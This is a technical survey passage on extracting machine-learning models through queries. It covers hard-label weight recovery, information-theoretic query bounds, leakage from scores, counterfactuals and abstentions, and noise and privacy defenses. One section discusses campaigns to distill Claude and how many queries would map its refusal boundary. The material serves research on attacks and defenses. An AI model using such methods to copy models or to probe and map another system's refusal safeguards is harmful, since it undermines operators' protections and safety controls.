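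Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recover the weights from these bends. "Hard-label" means that the observer sees only the winning label. The attack works as follows:

1. The observer bisects between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary, and uses further bisections to measure the boundary's direction there.
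2. The observer follows the boundary until it bends. At the bend, some neuron's sum is exactly zero.
3. Bends caused by the same first-layer neuron lie on one flat surface. The direction of that surface gives the neuron's weights, up to their scale and which side of the surface is the active one.
4. To find the active side, the observer moves along the boundary in both directions and records how far away the next bend caused by a later layer is. It tends to be closer on the active side, because there the neuron's output changes too and makes later neurons switch sooner. A majority vote over 100 to 1,000 starting points decides.
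5. With the first layer known, the observer can compute what the second layer receives and repeat the process.

The number of queries Carlini and colleagues' method needs grows polynomially with the size of the network, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published earlier the same year, proposed a method that takes about d × 2^n × log₂(1/ε) queries for d inputs, n neurons and precision ε. With 1,024 inputs, four neurons and a precision of one in 100,000, this is about 270,000 queries. With 784 inputs and 64 neurons at the same precision, it is about 2 × 10²³. Carlini and colleagues describe the earlier method's query count as polynomial, which contradicts the earlier paper's estimate, but both papers say its computing time is exponential.

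Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a network with 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They report recovering all the parameters, but they used more than the network's labels. To save time, they computed the boundary's direction from the network's actual weights, skipped the slow step of grouping bends by neuron, and, when attacking each layer, assumed they knew the earlier ones perfectly.

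The claim that the number of queries is polynomial also depends on how often neurons switch. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in trained networks stay active on nearly every input, and that the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grows exponentially in deeper layers. A neuron that never switches causes no bend, so the attack can't recover its weights, and leaving it out prevents the attack from recovering later layers correctly. But such a neuron only passes on a weighted sum, so its effect can be combined with the next layer's weights, and Ito and colleagues estimate the combined effect from the bends that layer causes. Their copy gives the same answers as the original as long as these neurons stay active, though its weights may differ.

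### What the newest attacks recovered

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that they had partially recovered a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, using labels alone. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. For the third layer, about 4.9 billion queries recovered 26 of the 64 neurons. The team also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with about 2.1 billion queries. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights all over the image, so bends in the decision boundary caused by different neurons help determine the same weights.

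Their main improvement was in computing time. They recovered the second layer of the first network in 4.2 hours and estimate that Carlini and colleagues' way of grouping the bends would have taken about two months with the same number of queries.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out every step of model extraction on trained networks using only labels. They believe they are the first to do so for deep networks of this kind. Carlini and colleagues had recently added a complete label-only attack to their paper, but it targeted an artificial network with specially arranged weights that make the active side easy to find.

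The new method finds the active side without extra queries, because the observer already knows the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend. On the active side, that direction includes a contribution from the neuron's own weights, so it tends to line up more strongly with them, positively or negatively. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough to see the difference. In a noise-free test on a larger network, the method got 506 of 510 neurons right. The older method got 337 right from the same bends, which were fewer than it was designed for.

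Ito and colleagues attacked four networks, each with 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Two classified handwritten digits and two classified pictures of clothing. Copying each four-layer network took about 5.3 billion queries, and copying each six-layer network took about 106 billion. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs.

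Those test inputs were random noise, not digits or clothes, so the result doesn't measure how often the copies agree on ordinary images. The attack also left out neurons that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs, and some of these may matter more for real images. But the weights it recovered were very accurate, with an error for each hidden neuron of less than a hundred-thousandth of the length of its weight vector.

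All these attacks assume that the observer knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as input, and that the system calculates with high precision. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, address the case where the layout is unknown.

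### The minimum from counting

We can compare these numbers with a lower bound that applies to any method. Suppose the system is one of 2^b equally likely models, any two of which differ on at least one input, and each answer is yes or no. The trace-counting argument that gave ten answers for the noiseless gate shows that an observer with b − 1 answers identifies the right model at most half the time, so being right 90% of the time takes at least b answers. For a network with 100,000 independent 32-bit weights, the minimum is 3.2 million answers. With ten possible labels, each answer can carry up to 3.32 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 963,000.

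The bound counts only models that behave differently, so it is slightly lower once we allow for rescaling or reordering a network's neurons, which changes its weights but not its answers. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* allows for rescaling by counting 64(m − n) unknown bits for a network with m 64-bit parameters and n neurons. For Carlini and colleagues' network, this leaves nearly 60 million bits, and reordering removes only about 5,300 more. When the observer sees only labels, adding the same amount to the scores of all ten classes also leaves the answers unchanged, but this too barely lowers the bound.

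Dead neurons, which are never active, can further lower the amount of information an observer needs, because their weights don't affect any answer. Knowing how the weights were produced can lower it even more. Someone who had the training data and the exact training program, but not the 32-bit random seed, would have only 32 bits to learn, although finding the seed might take billions of training runs.

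The table applies the counting bound to Ito and colleagues' digit networks. It assumes that the observer wants the precision they achieved, about 17 bits per weight, and that every label carries the full 3.32 bits.

| Hidden layers | Weights to learn, after rescaling | Minimum from counting | Queries used | Queries used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,482 | about 68,000 | 5.3 billion | about 80,000 |
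| 6 | 13,994 | about 70,000 | 106 billion | about 1.5 million |

Almost all the queries went into finding bends and measuring the boundary's direction on either side of them. This took about 265,000 queries per bend in both networks, but the attack collected 20,000 bends for the smaller network and 400,000 for the larger one, or about 300 and 4,300 per recovered hidden neuron. Many of these bends gave the observer little new information, while a few weights affected only rare bends that took a long search to find. A counting argument assumes that every answer provides new information, so it does not account for this repetition. It does not rule out attacks that use far fewer queries, but it does not show that any exist.

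### Copies that only need to agree most of the time

As with an approximate threshold, a copy with small disagreement needs far fewer answers than a functionally equivalent one, since many models behave almost like the original on the inputs that matter. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always blank, so the weights attached to them hardly affect the answer. A copy can get those weights wrong and still have high fidelity on digits. A functionally equivalent copy needs them to be right because it must match the original on every input, including pictures with bright corners. The last few bits of the other weights also make little difference, except for inputs very close to the boundary.

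In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) trained copies of several image and text classifiers using about 1,000 to 8,500 labels each. They drew their queries from public data that differed from the private training data. In each round, their method picks inputs about which the current copy is uncertain, narrows these to a varied selection, and keeps those on which the copy seems likely to differ from the original. The copies reached roughly 60% to 95% of the originals' accuracy.

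If each label had ten possible values, 8,500 labels would carry at most about 28,000 bits, enough to specify fewer than 900 independent 32-bit weights. Modern image classifiers often have millions of weights, so most of what determines such a copy's weights must come from elsewhere, such as the inputs, the choice of network and the training procedure.

Training also has limits if the goal is high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that a broad class of learning methods, including the gradient descent normally used to train neural networks, needs a number of examples exponential in the depth of the network to match deep networks with random weights. This is a worst-case limit, since trained networks may be easier to learn than random ones. It also doesn't apply to methods that use individual answers at carefully chosen points, such as the attacks based on bends.

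### How much comes from the observer's own data

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested how much an attacker gains from the target model's answers and how much from already having suitable inputs. One target sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.54% accuracy. They gave the attacker a random part of the target's training images, had the target label them, and trained a copy on the labeled images. The copy reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the images and 92.09% with 50%. In a test with a text classifier, the copies reached 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with 83.64% for the target.

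Shafran and colleagues then trained copies on the same images with the true labels, without consulting the target. These copies did about as well as those trained on the target's labels, and copies that received the target's full list of probabilities learned no faster. They conclude that an attacker who has good data uses the target mainly as a labelling service, which may not be the cheapest one available.

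Attackers without such data can compensate with more queries. One method that generates its own images used 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues calculate that labelling the 60,000 original images would cost about $2,400, so the 20 million queries save money only if each costs less than $0.00012. Extra queries with other kinds of images improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

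The help an attacker gets from unrelated images depends on the target answering them informatively. Shafran and colleagues altered their targets to give plausible but false answers when their confidence was low. Attackers who relied on unrelated images then did clearly worse, sometimes worse than without them. The effect was weaker for text when the attacker's sentences resembled the target's data. Such resemblance may also help explain Karmakar and Basu's results, since public photographs can resemble the private ones even if they show different things.

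These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that the answers are useless for locating the boundary. The photograph classifier was wrong on 4.46% of test images, and the copy made with half the data was wrong on 7.91%. The two could therefore disagree on anywhere from 3.45% of the images, if the copy repeated all the original's mistakes, to 12.37%, if they were never wrong on the same image. The comparison with true labels is also weak because a network usually gives the true label for nearly every image it was trained on, so the target's answers probably differed very little from the true labels. Its answers on new images would reveal more about its boundary, because they would include mistakes that can't be predicted from the true labels.

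### Copying language models

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disclosed campaigns to copy them. It said the copiers had about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 accounts, or around 670 per account. Copiers usually use such exchanges for distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's replies.

The counting bound is weak in this case because a written reply can carry far more information than a label. Suppose each reply had 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. Sixteen million replies could then carry at most 270 billion bits, about twice the number needed to store 8 billion weights of 16 bits each. The real figure would be far lower because text is mostly predictable. Some of the unpredictability also comes from the random choice of words, which reveals nothing about the model.

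Whether distillation copies the original's boundary depends on the requests used. A copier who wants a model that writes good code will mostly ask for code, and the original will answer nearly all of those requests. The answers reveal little about where the original starts to refuse, just as testing a gate only with scores below 0.5 can't reveal whether its threshold is 0.7 or 0.8. The copy will still refuse some requests, but which ones will depend largely on its earlier training and any safety training the copier adds.

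Distillation can transfer part of the original model's refusal boundary if the training data includes its refusals, since the copy may learn to refuse similar requests. But someone who only wants the original's skills has little reason to collect refusals, and may remove them because they contain no useful work. A coding or mathematics test wouldn't reveal a difference in refusals, because it measures accuracy. To measure how closely the copy matches the original's boundary, an evaluator would have to give both models the same borderline requests many times and compare how often each refuses.

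Such a campaign probably copies mainly skills, and for skills the original model's answers may be more useful than they were in Shafran and colleagues' tests, which used images and sentences that already had true labels. Paying people to write worked solutions to difficult programming problems is expensive, so a model that supplies millions of them saves the copier a lot of money, even if it serves only as a labelling service.

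The copiers had enough exchanges to study Claude's refusals. Telling a refusal rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 650 replies per request, so sixteen million exchanges would cover nearly 25,000 requests, provided that the copiers could find requests close to the boundary.

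## What scores, explanations and abstentions add to a bare yes or no

Many systems reply with more than a label. A lender may report a score with its decision, or tell a rejected applicant which change would have led to approval. A fraud filter may reply "review needed" instead of giving a decision. These replies can carry more information about the boundary than a yes or no, and some reduce the number of queries an observer needs from thousands to one.

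### Ranking two kinds of reply

If an observer can use one kind of reply to simulate another, the first kind is at least as informative as the second. For example, answers from the gate with 10% noise are more informative than answers from the gate with 40% noise, because an observer who flips each of the cleaner answers with probability 0.375 gets exactly 40% false answers. An observer with the cleaner answers can therefore do anything that the noisier ones allow. Statisticians call this kind of simulation garbling, and the ranking it produces is Blackwell's order.

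*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points out that the same garbling has to work for every candidate boundary, because the observer doesn't know which candidate is true. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of Blackwell's theorem that adds the harder converse. If one kind of reply is at least as useful as a second kind for every decision and every set of prior probabilities, then the second must be a garbling of the first.

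Some pairs of reply types can't be ranked by how informative they are. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) gives a simple test for this. If two users with different aims strictly prefer different replies, neither reply is a garbling of the other. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 0.5 or more, and it can publish either the decision or the score rounded to one decimal. If an applicant's true score is 0.47, an observer who wants to know whether the lender approved them needs the decision, because the rounded score of 0.5 fits both answers. But the decision can't help an observer tell a score of 0.6 from one of 0.9, because the lender approves both, so that observer needs the rounded score.

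Mutual information can rank any two systems, even when Blackwell's order cannot, but a reply that carries fewer bits can still be more useful to a particular attacker. Rauh and colleagues construct an example with three candidates, X, Y and Z, which have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. System A replies "low" two-thirds of the time under X or Y and never under Z. System B replies "low" always under X, one-third of the time under Y and never under Z. B's reply carries 0.66 bits about the candidate and A's carries 0.31. But an attacker who gains only by correctly naming Y or Z succeeds 50% of the time with A and 37.5% of the time with B, because much of B's extra information is about X.

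### One counterfactual from the gate

A counterfactual gives the nearest input that would have received the other answer. Suppose the observer submits a score of 0 to the noiseless gate. The gate accepts 0 whatever its threshold is, so the label carries no information. The counterfactual is the lowest rejected score, which is the threshold. It identifies one of 1,024 possible positions and so carries all ten bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes or no.

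A single counterfactual also finds the hidden interval of accepted scores, because the counterfactual for a rejected score of 0 is the interval's lower end. An observer with only labels needed 899 queries to find it.

Fano's inequality still applies to these replies, but each answer can leak more. A reply with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. If the gate rounded its counterfactuals up to the next tenth, they would still be valid, because the gate rejects every score above the threshold. The ten possible replies would carry at most 3.32 bits, leaving about 102 possible thresholds. The observer could then find the right one with seven yes-or-no answers.

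### Scores

If a random system reports its exact acceptance probability, an observer can learn it from one reply. Without that report, telling an acceptance rate of 50% from one of 55% took about 650 answers. The soft gate's acceptance probability falls by 0.04 for every 0.01 increase in the submitted score. If the gate reports a probability of 0.62 for a score of 0.5, an observer who knows this slope can calculate that the threshold is 0.53.

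Rounding this probability to two decimals loses little information, because an error of 0.005 in the probability shifts the estimated threshold by only 0.00125. To get the same precision from accept-or-reject answers, the observer would have to distinguish thresholds 0.0025 apart, which takes more than 1,800 answers for an error rate below 10%.

Exact scores are also why Tramèr and colleagues needed only 101 queries for a logistic regression with 100 features. The observer can recover the weighted sum from each score s by computing ln(s/(1 − s)). If every feature is zero, the sum is the constant term b. Setting feature i to 1 and the rest to zero gives b + wᵢ, so each further query reveals one weight. Any other 101 inputs also work if their equations are independent.

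These equations recover the score but not necessarily the decision, since the operator may use a secret cut-off other than 0.5. But once the observer has the weights, they can construct an input with any score, so they can find the cut-off to within 0.001 by bisection, using ten labels. A risk score is much less revealing when the observer can't control it or see the decision, because it shows where a payment falls on the scale but not where the shop starts to refuse payments.

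Rounding makes the weights harder to recover. A score of 0.82 means only that the weighted sum is between 1.48 and 1.55, and every sum above 5.3 appears as 1.00. A two-decimal score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.66 bits. Specifying the boundary with 20 bits for each of 100 unknowns takes 2,000 bits, so the observer needs at least 301 rounded scores.

But rounding doesn't limit the final precision. The reported score changes from 0.50 to 0.51 where the true score is 0.505, and the observer can locate that step by bisection as precisely as any other boundary. If the system accepts extreme inputs, the observer can learn faster by giving two features very large values whose contributions almost cancel. A tiny error in the estimate of either weight then shifts the score by many hundredths from the predicted value, so each reply again provides several bits.

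### Counterfactuals from linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual (the nearest input that gets the other answer) can replace all of these queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on how the service measures distance. Suppose the boundary is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and the observer submits (3, 0). Under straight-line distance, the counterfactual is (1.8, 0.6). The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change of (−1.2, 0.6) is proportional to the weights (2, −1). The boundary also passes through the counterfactual, which fixes its position. One label then shows which side the classifier accepts.

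If the service instead adds up the changes to all the features, the counterfactual is (1.5, 0). It changes only the feature with the larger weight and shows little about the other feature's weight. If the service counts only the largest change, the counterfactual is (2, 1), which reveals only the signs of the weights. Straight-line distance is differentiable everywhere except at zero, so its gradient determines the boundary's direction. The other two measures have corners, where many boundary directions fit the same counterfactual. For these two measures, Otto and colleagues give a method that normally takes p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. Each counterfactual gives a point on the boundary, and p independent points determine the boundary.

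| Reply from a linear classifier with 100 features | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| Label only | about 2,000 |
| Score rounded to two decimals | at least 301 |
| Exact score | 101 |
| Counterfactual, sum of changes or largest change | 101 |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1, plus one label |

The last two rows assume that the observer can submit any real numbers, knows the distance measure and always receives the exact nearest point. A lender can't tell applicants to become younger or have 1.8 children. Once it rules out such changes, the counterfactual it returns may no longer be the nearest point on the boundary.

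A service can also add a safety margin, so that small changes to the counterfactual don't reverse the decision again. Otto and colleagues find that this roughly doubles the number of queries, because the observer then also needs a label for each input. They assume the observer knows the margin's size. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes a method that can work without that knowledge. The observer submits the counterfactual and receives a second one on the original side of the boundary. For a linear model, the line between the two is at right angles to the boundary, and if the margin is the same on both sides, the boundary passes through the midpoint.

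Counterfactuals also help passive observers. If the nearest input with the other answer is a distance r away, every input closer than r must get the same answer as the original, so a single reply reveals the labels of a whole region around the input.

### Counterfactuals from curved boundaries and decision trees

Counterfactuals save much less when the boundary curves in many dimensions. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) assumes that the boundary is smooth and that the accepted region is convex, meaning a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves it. The service gives each rejected applicant the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance. From each one, the observer learns where the boundary is and which way it faces there, and can draw a flat surface that touches it at that point. The observer's copy accepts inputs on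 the inner side of all these surfaces.

Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, with n random queries and d features, the expected disagreement on evenly spread inputs falls like n^(−2/(d−1)) for large n. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 1% takes about ten counterfactuals with two features, 100 with three and a billion with ten. An active observer who sees only labels also needs on the order of a billion answers for a smooth boundary with ten features, apart from a logarithmic factor for the bisections. Counterfactuals therefore let an observer with random queries do about as well as one who chooses each query but sees only labels, though at these rates both need far more queries as the number of features grows.

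A concave boundary is harder to copy because two rejected inputs that are close together can have counterfactuals far apart, so the observer needs many more queries to cover the boundary evenly. Dissanayake and Dutta also found that a copy trained on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary accepted examples places its boundary too far into the rejected region. This happens because training tends to leave a gap between the examples and the boundary, and counterfactuals already lie almost on the true boundary. Their alternative treats counterfactuals differently from other examples, and they report that it beat an earlier attack on four real datasets.

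An observer who can request counterfactuals can copy a decision tree exactly. A tree compares one feature at a time with a cut-off, so its boundary consists of flat pieces, each at right angles to an axis. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume that the observer can name a box of inputs and ask for the nearest counterfactual inside it. In their example, the observer queries the centre of the full range, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a cut-off of 0.4 on the second feature. The observer splits the box there and repeats the process in both halves. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label and the observer can stop searching it. A finite set of labels cannot establish that a whole box has one label without further assumptions.

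In the worst case, the number of queries is about twice the number of boxes in the grid formed by all the cut-offs. Two features with three cut-offs each give 16 boxes and up to 31 queries, but ten such features give about a million boxes and up to 2.1 million queries. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly divides the input space in this way has a better worst-case guarantee. Trees trained on datasets such as income and credit records needed far fewer queries than the worst case. The attack copied them exactly, with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older method that needs to know which leaf each input reaches. It also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

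These tests used a solver that always finds the nearest counterfactual. Many services use faster, approximate methods, which weaken the attack's proof because a failed search no longer shows that a whole box has one label. But two earlier attacks that train a copy on counterfactuals did better with approximate ones, which Khouna and colleagues attribute to their greater variety.

### Two ways to abstain

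An operator can withhold information by declining to decide some cases. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares two rules for choosing those cases when the operator can abstain on only a limited share of ordinary inputs. Random abstention declines each input with the same probability. Near-boundary abstention declines every input within a distance δ of the boundary, with δ chosen to reach the same limit.

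With an allowance of 30% and evenly spread scores, the near-boundary rule makes the gate abstain on all scores within 0.15 of the threshold. This stops an attacker who already knows the threshold and wants a score just below it to be accepted. Under random abstention, the same attacker succeeds on 70% of tries. But a near-boundary abstention shows an observer who doesn't know the threshold that it lies within 0.15 of the submitted score, while a random abstention gives no information about where it is.

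Gaikwad proves that, for any allowance below one half, an observer can't use either rule's replies to simulate the other's. Suppose the near-boundary gate abstains at 0.5. A gate with random abstention would accept 70% of the time if the threshold were 0.55 and reject 70% of the time if it were 0.45. The observer sees the same abstention in both cases, so they would have to turn it into an acceptance 70% of the time and a rejection 70% of the time, which is impossible. Conversely, a gate with random abstention responds to 0.5 the same way whether the threshold is 0.55 or 0.9, but the near-boundary gate abstains only in the first case.

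Gaikwad also gives the number of queries needed to copy a boundary with VC dimension d to within a disagreement of ε. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, this number is d log(1/ε) when the system abstains near the boundary and, at worst, d/ε when it abstains at random. The worst case occurs when the disagreement coefficient is close to its maximum of 1/ε. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and 30% abstentions, the formulas give about 66 and 1,430 queries.

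The gap disappears for a single threshold, as Gaikwad acknowledges. On the noiseless gate with 30% random abstentions, bisection takes about 14 queries on average, because the observer has to repeat unanswered queries. With near-boundary abstention, the observer needs at most ten, because they can place each query so that the edge of the abstention zone splits the remaining thresholds in half. The preprint argues that no algorithm can close the gap at unfavourable distributions because neither rule can simulate the other. But the result about simulation concerns single replies, and its proof uses thresholds, for which the gap is only a factor of 1/0.7. An observer who has found the threshold can simulate either gate, whichever one they queried.

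### Does the lower bound hold for an active observer?

The proof of the d/ε lower bound uses d special inputs whose labels can occur in any combination. Together they make up only a small multiple of ε of ordinary traffic, and all the candidates agree on everything else. The bound is correct for a passive observer, who samples from ordinary traffic and so rarely sees any of these inputs. However, the preprint's model lets the observer submit any input, and the proof assumes without good reason that this observer still reaches each special input with a probability of only about ε/d per query. An active observer who knows the candidate set can submit all d inputs directly. With d = 10 and 30% random abstentions, this takes about 14 queries, however small ε is.

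The fast rate for near-boundary abstention doesn't justify the comparison. Its proof assumes that the label changes only once along certain lines and uses bisection on each line. Bisection needs only the labels, so random abstention slows it only through the queries that go unanswered. Where the theorem applies, the gap for an observer who can query freely is therefore a factor of 1/0.7 at 30% abstention, not 1/ε.

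The theorem also requires δ to be no larger than about ε/2. On the gate with evenly spread scores and a target of 1%, the operator could then abstain on only about 1% of scores, compared with 30% in the example. Gaikwad argues that a wider zone limits the observer's precision to about δ unless they know δ exactly and can use the zone's edge. But if the zone is symmetric and has sharp edges, an observer who doesn't know δ can find both edges by bisection and take the midpoint. This takes about 20 queries on the gate, provided both edges lie between 0 and 1.

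Abstention near the boundary can reveal a lot even when labels reveal little. Suppose the filter with the hidden interval abstains on every score within 0.05 of either end of the interval, or about 10% of all scores. At least one of ten evenly spaced queries will land in this zone, and seven more can identify the interval. With random abstention at the same rate, identifying the interval with 90% probability takes about 1,000 queries. The preprint describes this kind of gap, but its theorems don't cover this example because the zone is wide and the label changes twice along the line.

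Gaikwad considers mixing the two rules as a compromise. If the gate uses each rule half the time, with a 30% allowance, an attacker who knows the threshold needs 2.9 tries on average, compared with 1.4 under random abstention alone. Raising the average to 100 tries would require using the random rule for only 1.4% of replies. If the label changes only once along the lines the observer searches, mixing helps the operator little, because the observer can learn the boundary quickly under either rule.

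### The seven tests and the 200-fold gap

Gaikwad's learning experiments test counterfactuals rather than abstention. Gaikwad treats both as signals that reveal closeness to the boundary, but a counterfactual carries far more information. In each of seven tasks, the target is a two-class logistic regression, and the observer trains a copy on the target's replies to random inputs. The table compares how many queries are needed for 2% disagreement between copy and target when the observer receives only labels and when each label comes with a counterfactual.

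| Task | Features | Queries with labels only, as a multiple of queries with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 68 | more than 25 |
| Type of question | 384 | 40 |
| Sentiment of a text | 384 | 200 |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 200 |
| Sports news | 384 | about 5 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | about 5 |
| T-shirt or pullover | 784 | about 10 |

The gap of "up to 200×" in the abstract comes from the comparison with random queries, although the abstract describes it as relative to a published attack that uses only labels. That attack, ActiveThief, chooses its queries, and Gaikwad ran it only on the income task. With 200 queries, its copy disagreed with the target on 5.3% of inputs, compared with 1.8% for the copy trained on counterfactuals. With 1,000 queries, the figures were 0.6% and 0.1%.

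These results also understate what counterfactuals reveal. The targets are linear and each counterfactual is the nearest point by straight-line distance, so Otto and colleagues' method would recover the whole boundary from one of them. On the income task, the copy trained on five counterfactuals still disagreed with the target on 12.4% of inputs. The fitted learning curves therefore depend heavily on how the copy was trained and provide little evidence about how fast the best observer could learn.

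A separate simulation tested abstention against an attacker who knows the boundary and looks for an accepted input near it. In 200 trials of up to 50 queries on each of two tasks, the attacker always succeeded when the system abstained at random 30% of the time, and never succeeded when it abstained near the boundary. But the near-boundary rule would decline about 90% of the available inputs, three times as many as the random rule, because the simulation set δ at the distance within which 90% of those inputs lie.

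## Hiding a boundary with noise, privacy guarantees and query limits

An operator who wants to keep a boundary secret can falsify some answers, limit how many each user gets, or turn away users whose queries look suspicious. Falsifying answers makes each answer reveal less, and the other two measures reduce the number of answers an observer can collect. The amount of protection depends on what the operator means by "secret" and on how many wrong or missing answers honest users will accept.

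### Three grades of secrecy

Perfect secrecy means the answers have the same distribution whatever the boundary is. The mutual information between the answers and the boundary is then zero, so even an endless trace doesn't improve the observer's initial guess. But a perfectly secret system is useless. The gate would have to accept a score of 0.5 equally often whether its threshold was 0.25 or 0.75. Since the correct answers are opposite, it would be wrong on that score at least half the time in one of the two cases.

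A weaker guarantee caps the mutual information between the boundary and the whole trace. With a cap of 5 bits, Fano's inequality keeps the observer's error probability on the gate at or above 0.4. The cap limits average leakage, but not how much is revealed on any one occasion. Suppose one gate reveals the first five of the ten binary digits of its threshold's position, while another reveals all ten digits with probability 1/2 and otherwise none. Both leak 5 bits on average, but the observer identifies the right threshold 3% of the time with the first gate and 50% of the time with the second.

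Differential privacy rules out both of these gates. It requires that, for every input, every answer and every pair of candidate boundaries, the answer be at most e^λ times as likely under one candidate as under the other. The number λ is the privacy parameter, which most papers write as ε, and λ = 0 is perfect secrecy. Neither gate has a finite λ, since each publishes digits that would be impossible under some other threshold. Differential privacy usually protects one person's record in a dataset, but here it protects the boundary.

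Differential privacy may give an operator more protection than it needs. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, consider a company that trains a model on its own files and wants to hide the trade secrets in them. They point out that differential privacy usually guards every bit about an item, including whether the item exists, whereas a business secret is typically much longer than one bit. They therefore cap the probability that an attacker reconstructs each secret. Similarly, a lender may not mind if applicants know that its cut-off lies between 0.6 and 0.7, as long as they can't find the exact figure. Differential privacy between all pairs of thresholds would hide the rough position as well, but it would give honest users more wrong answers.

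### From a privacy parameter to an error probability

The simplest private gate is the noisy one, which flips each answer with probability p. An answer is then at most (1 − p)/p times as likely under one threshold as under another, so λ = ln((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.4 the ratio is 1.5 and λ is 0.405.

Fano's inequality needs a KL divergence, which we can derive from λ. Let P and Q be the distributions of an answer under two candidates, and let L = ln(P/Q), which lies between −λ and λ. The divergence D is the average of L when P generates the answer. The average of e^(−L) is 1, because e^(−L) is Q/P. As a function of L, e^(−L) is convex, so between −λ and λ it never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values. Averaging that line gives 1 ≤ cosh λ − (D/λ) sinh λ, where cosh λ and sinh λ are half the sum and half the difference of e^λ and e^(−λ). Rearranged, this is

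D ≤ λ(e^λ − 1)/(e^λ + 1) nats.

This limit on the divergence holds for any kind of reply with this privacy parameter, and randomly flipping yes-or-no replies reaches it exactly. At λ = 0.405 the limit is 0.081 nats, or 0.117 bits. For small λ it is about λ²/2, so halving λ cuts it to about a quarter.

Forty answers therefore contribute at most 3.24 nats, however the observer chooses the queries. The gate's 1,024 thresholds amount to 6.93 nats of initial uncertainty, so the pairwise version of Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 1 − (3.24 + 0.69)/6.93, or 0.43. Ganesh and colleagues prove a generalisation that requires only a cap on the probability of the most likely candidate, so the candidates need not be equally likely. It also gives 0.43 for the gate. If we know that the noise consists of independent flips, we can use the mutual information of 0.029 bits per answer instead, and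 the bound rises to 0.78.

The worst-case guarantee weakens much faster than the average. After 40 answers, a single trace could be 1.5^40 (about 11 million) times as likely under one threshold as under another. This would require all 40 answers to favor the same threshold, which is very rare at this noise level.

This gate gives honest users the wrong answer 40% of the time, and no mechanism with the same λ can guarantee a lower error rate. Suppose two thresholds call for opposite answers at some score, and the gate wrongly accepts that score with probability w under one of them. Under the other threshold, where accepting is correct, it accepts with probability at most e^λ × w, so it wrongly rejects with probability at least 1 − e^λ × w. The larger of the two error rates is therefore at least 1/(1 + e^λ), which equals p. The table shows what the operator gets in return, using the short form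 of Fano's inequality and a 10% error for the observer.

| Wrong answers for honest users | Privacy parameter λ | Fewest answers the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.405 | 276 |
| 45% | 0.201 | 1,108 |
| 49% | 0.040 | about 27,700 |

### Averaging the noise away

Chandrasekaran and colleagues state a general result about removing independent noise by majority vote, for observers who can submit any input. If q clean answers are enough to copy a boundary with confidence 1 − δ, and no answer is wrong with probability above ρ, where ρ is less than 1/2, then

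8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

noisy answers are enough for confidence 1 − 2δ. For the gate at ρ = 0.4, with ten clean answers and 90% confidence, this comes to about 10,600 answers, or 1,060 repetitions of each question.

This figure is not a safe query limit, because it is the number of answers that suffice to locate the boundary, not the number necessary. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 231 repetitions per question, or 2,310 answers in total, are enough for bisection on the gate. The Burnashev–Zigangirov noisy search takes 479 on average, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 276. An operator who allowed 10,000 queries because the formula gives a slightly higher number would be allowing over twenty times what the better search needs on average.

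Chandrasekaran and colleagues also measured the effect of noise on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. Without noise, 900 queries recovered the direction of its weights to within 0.0001. With 40% of the labels flipped, a different method took 36,546 queries, about 41 times as many. That is close to the factor of 34 by which this noise reduces the leakage per answer. At the $0.0001 per query they quote for Amazon's service, the noise would raise the cost of the attack from $0.09 to $3.65, while making honest users' answers wrong 40% of the time.

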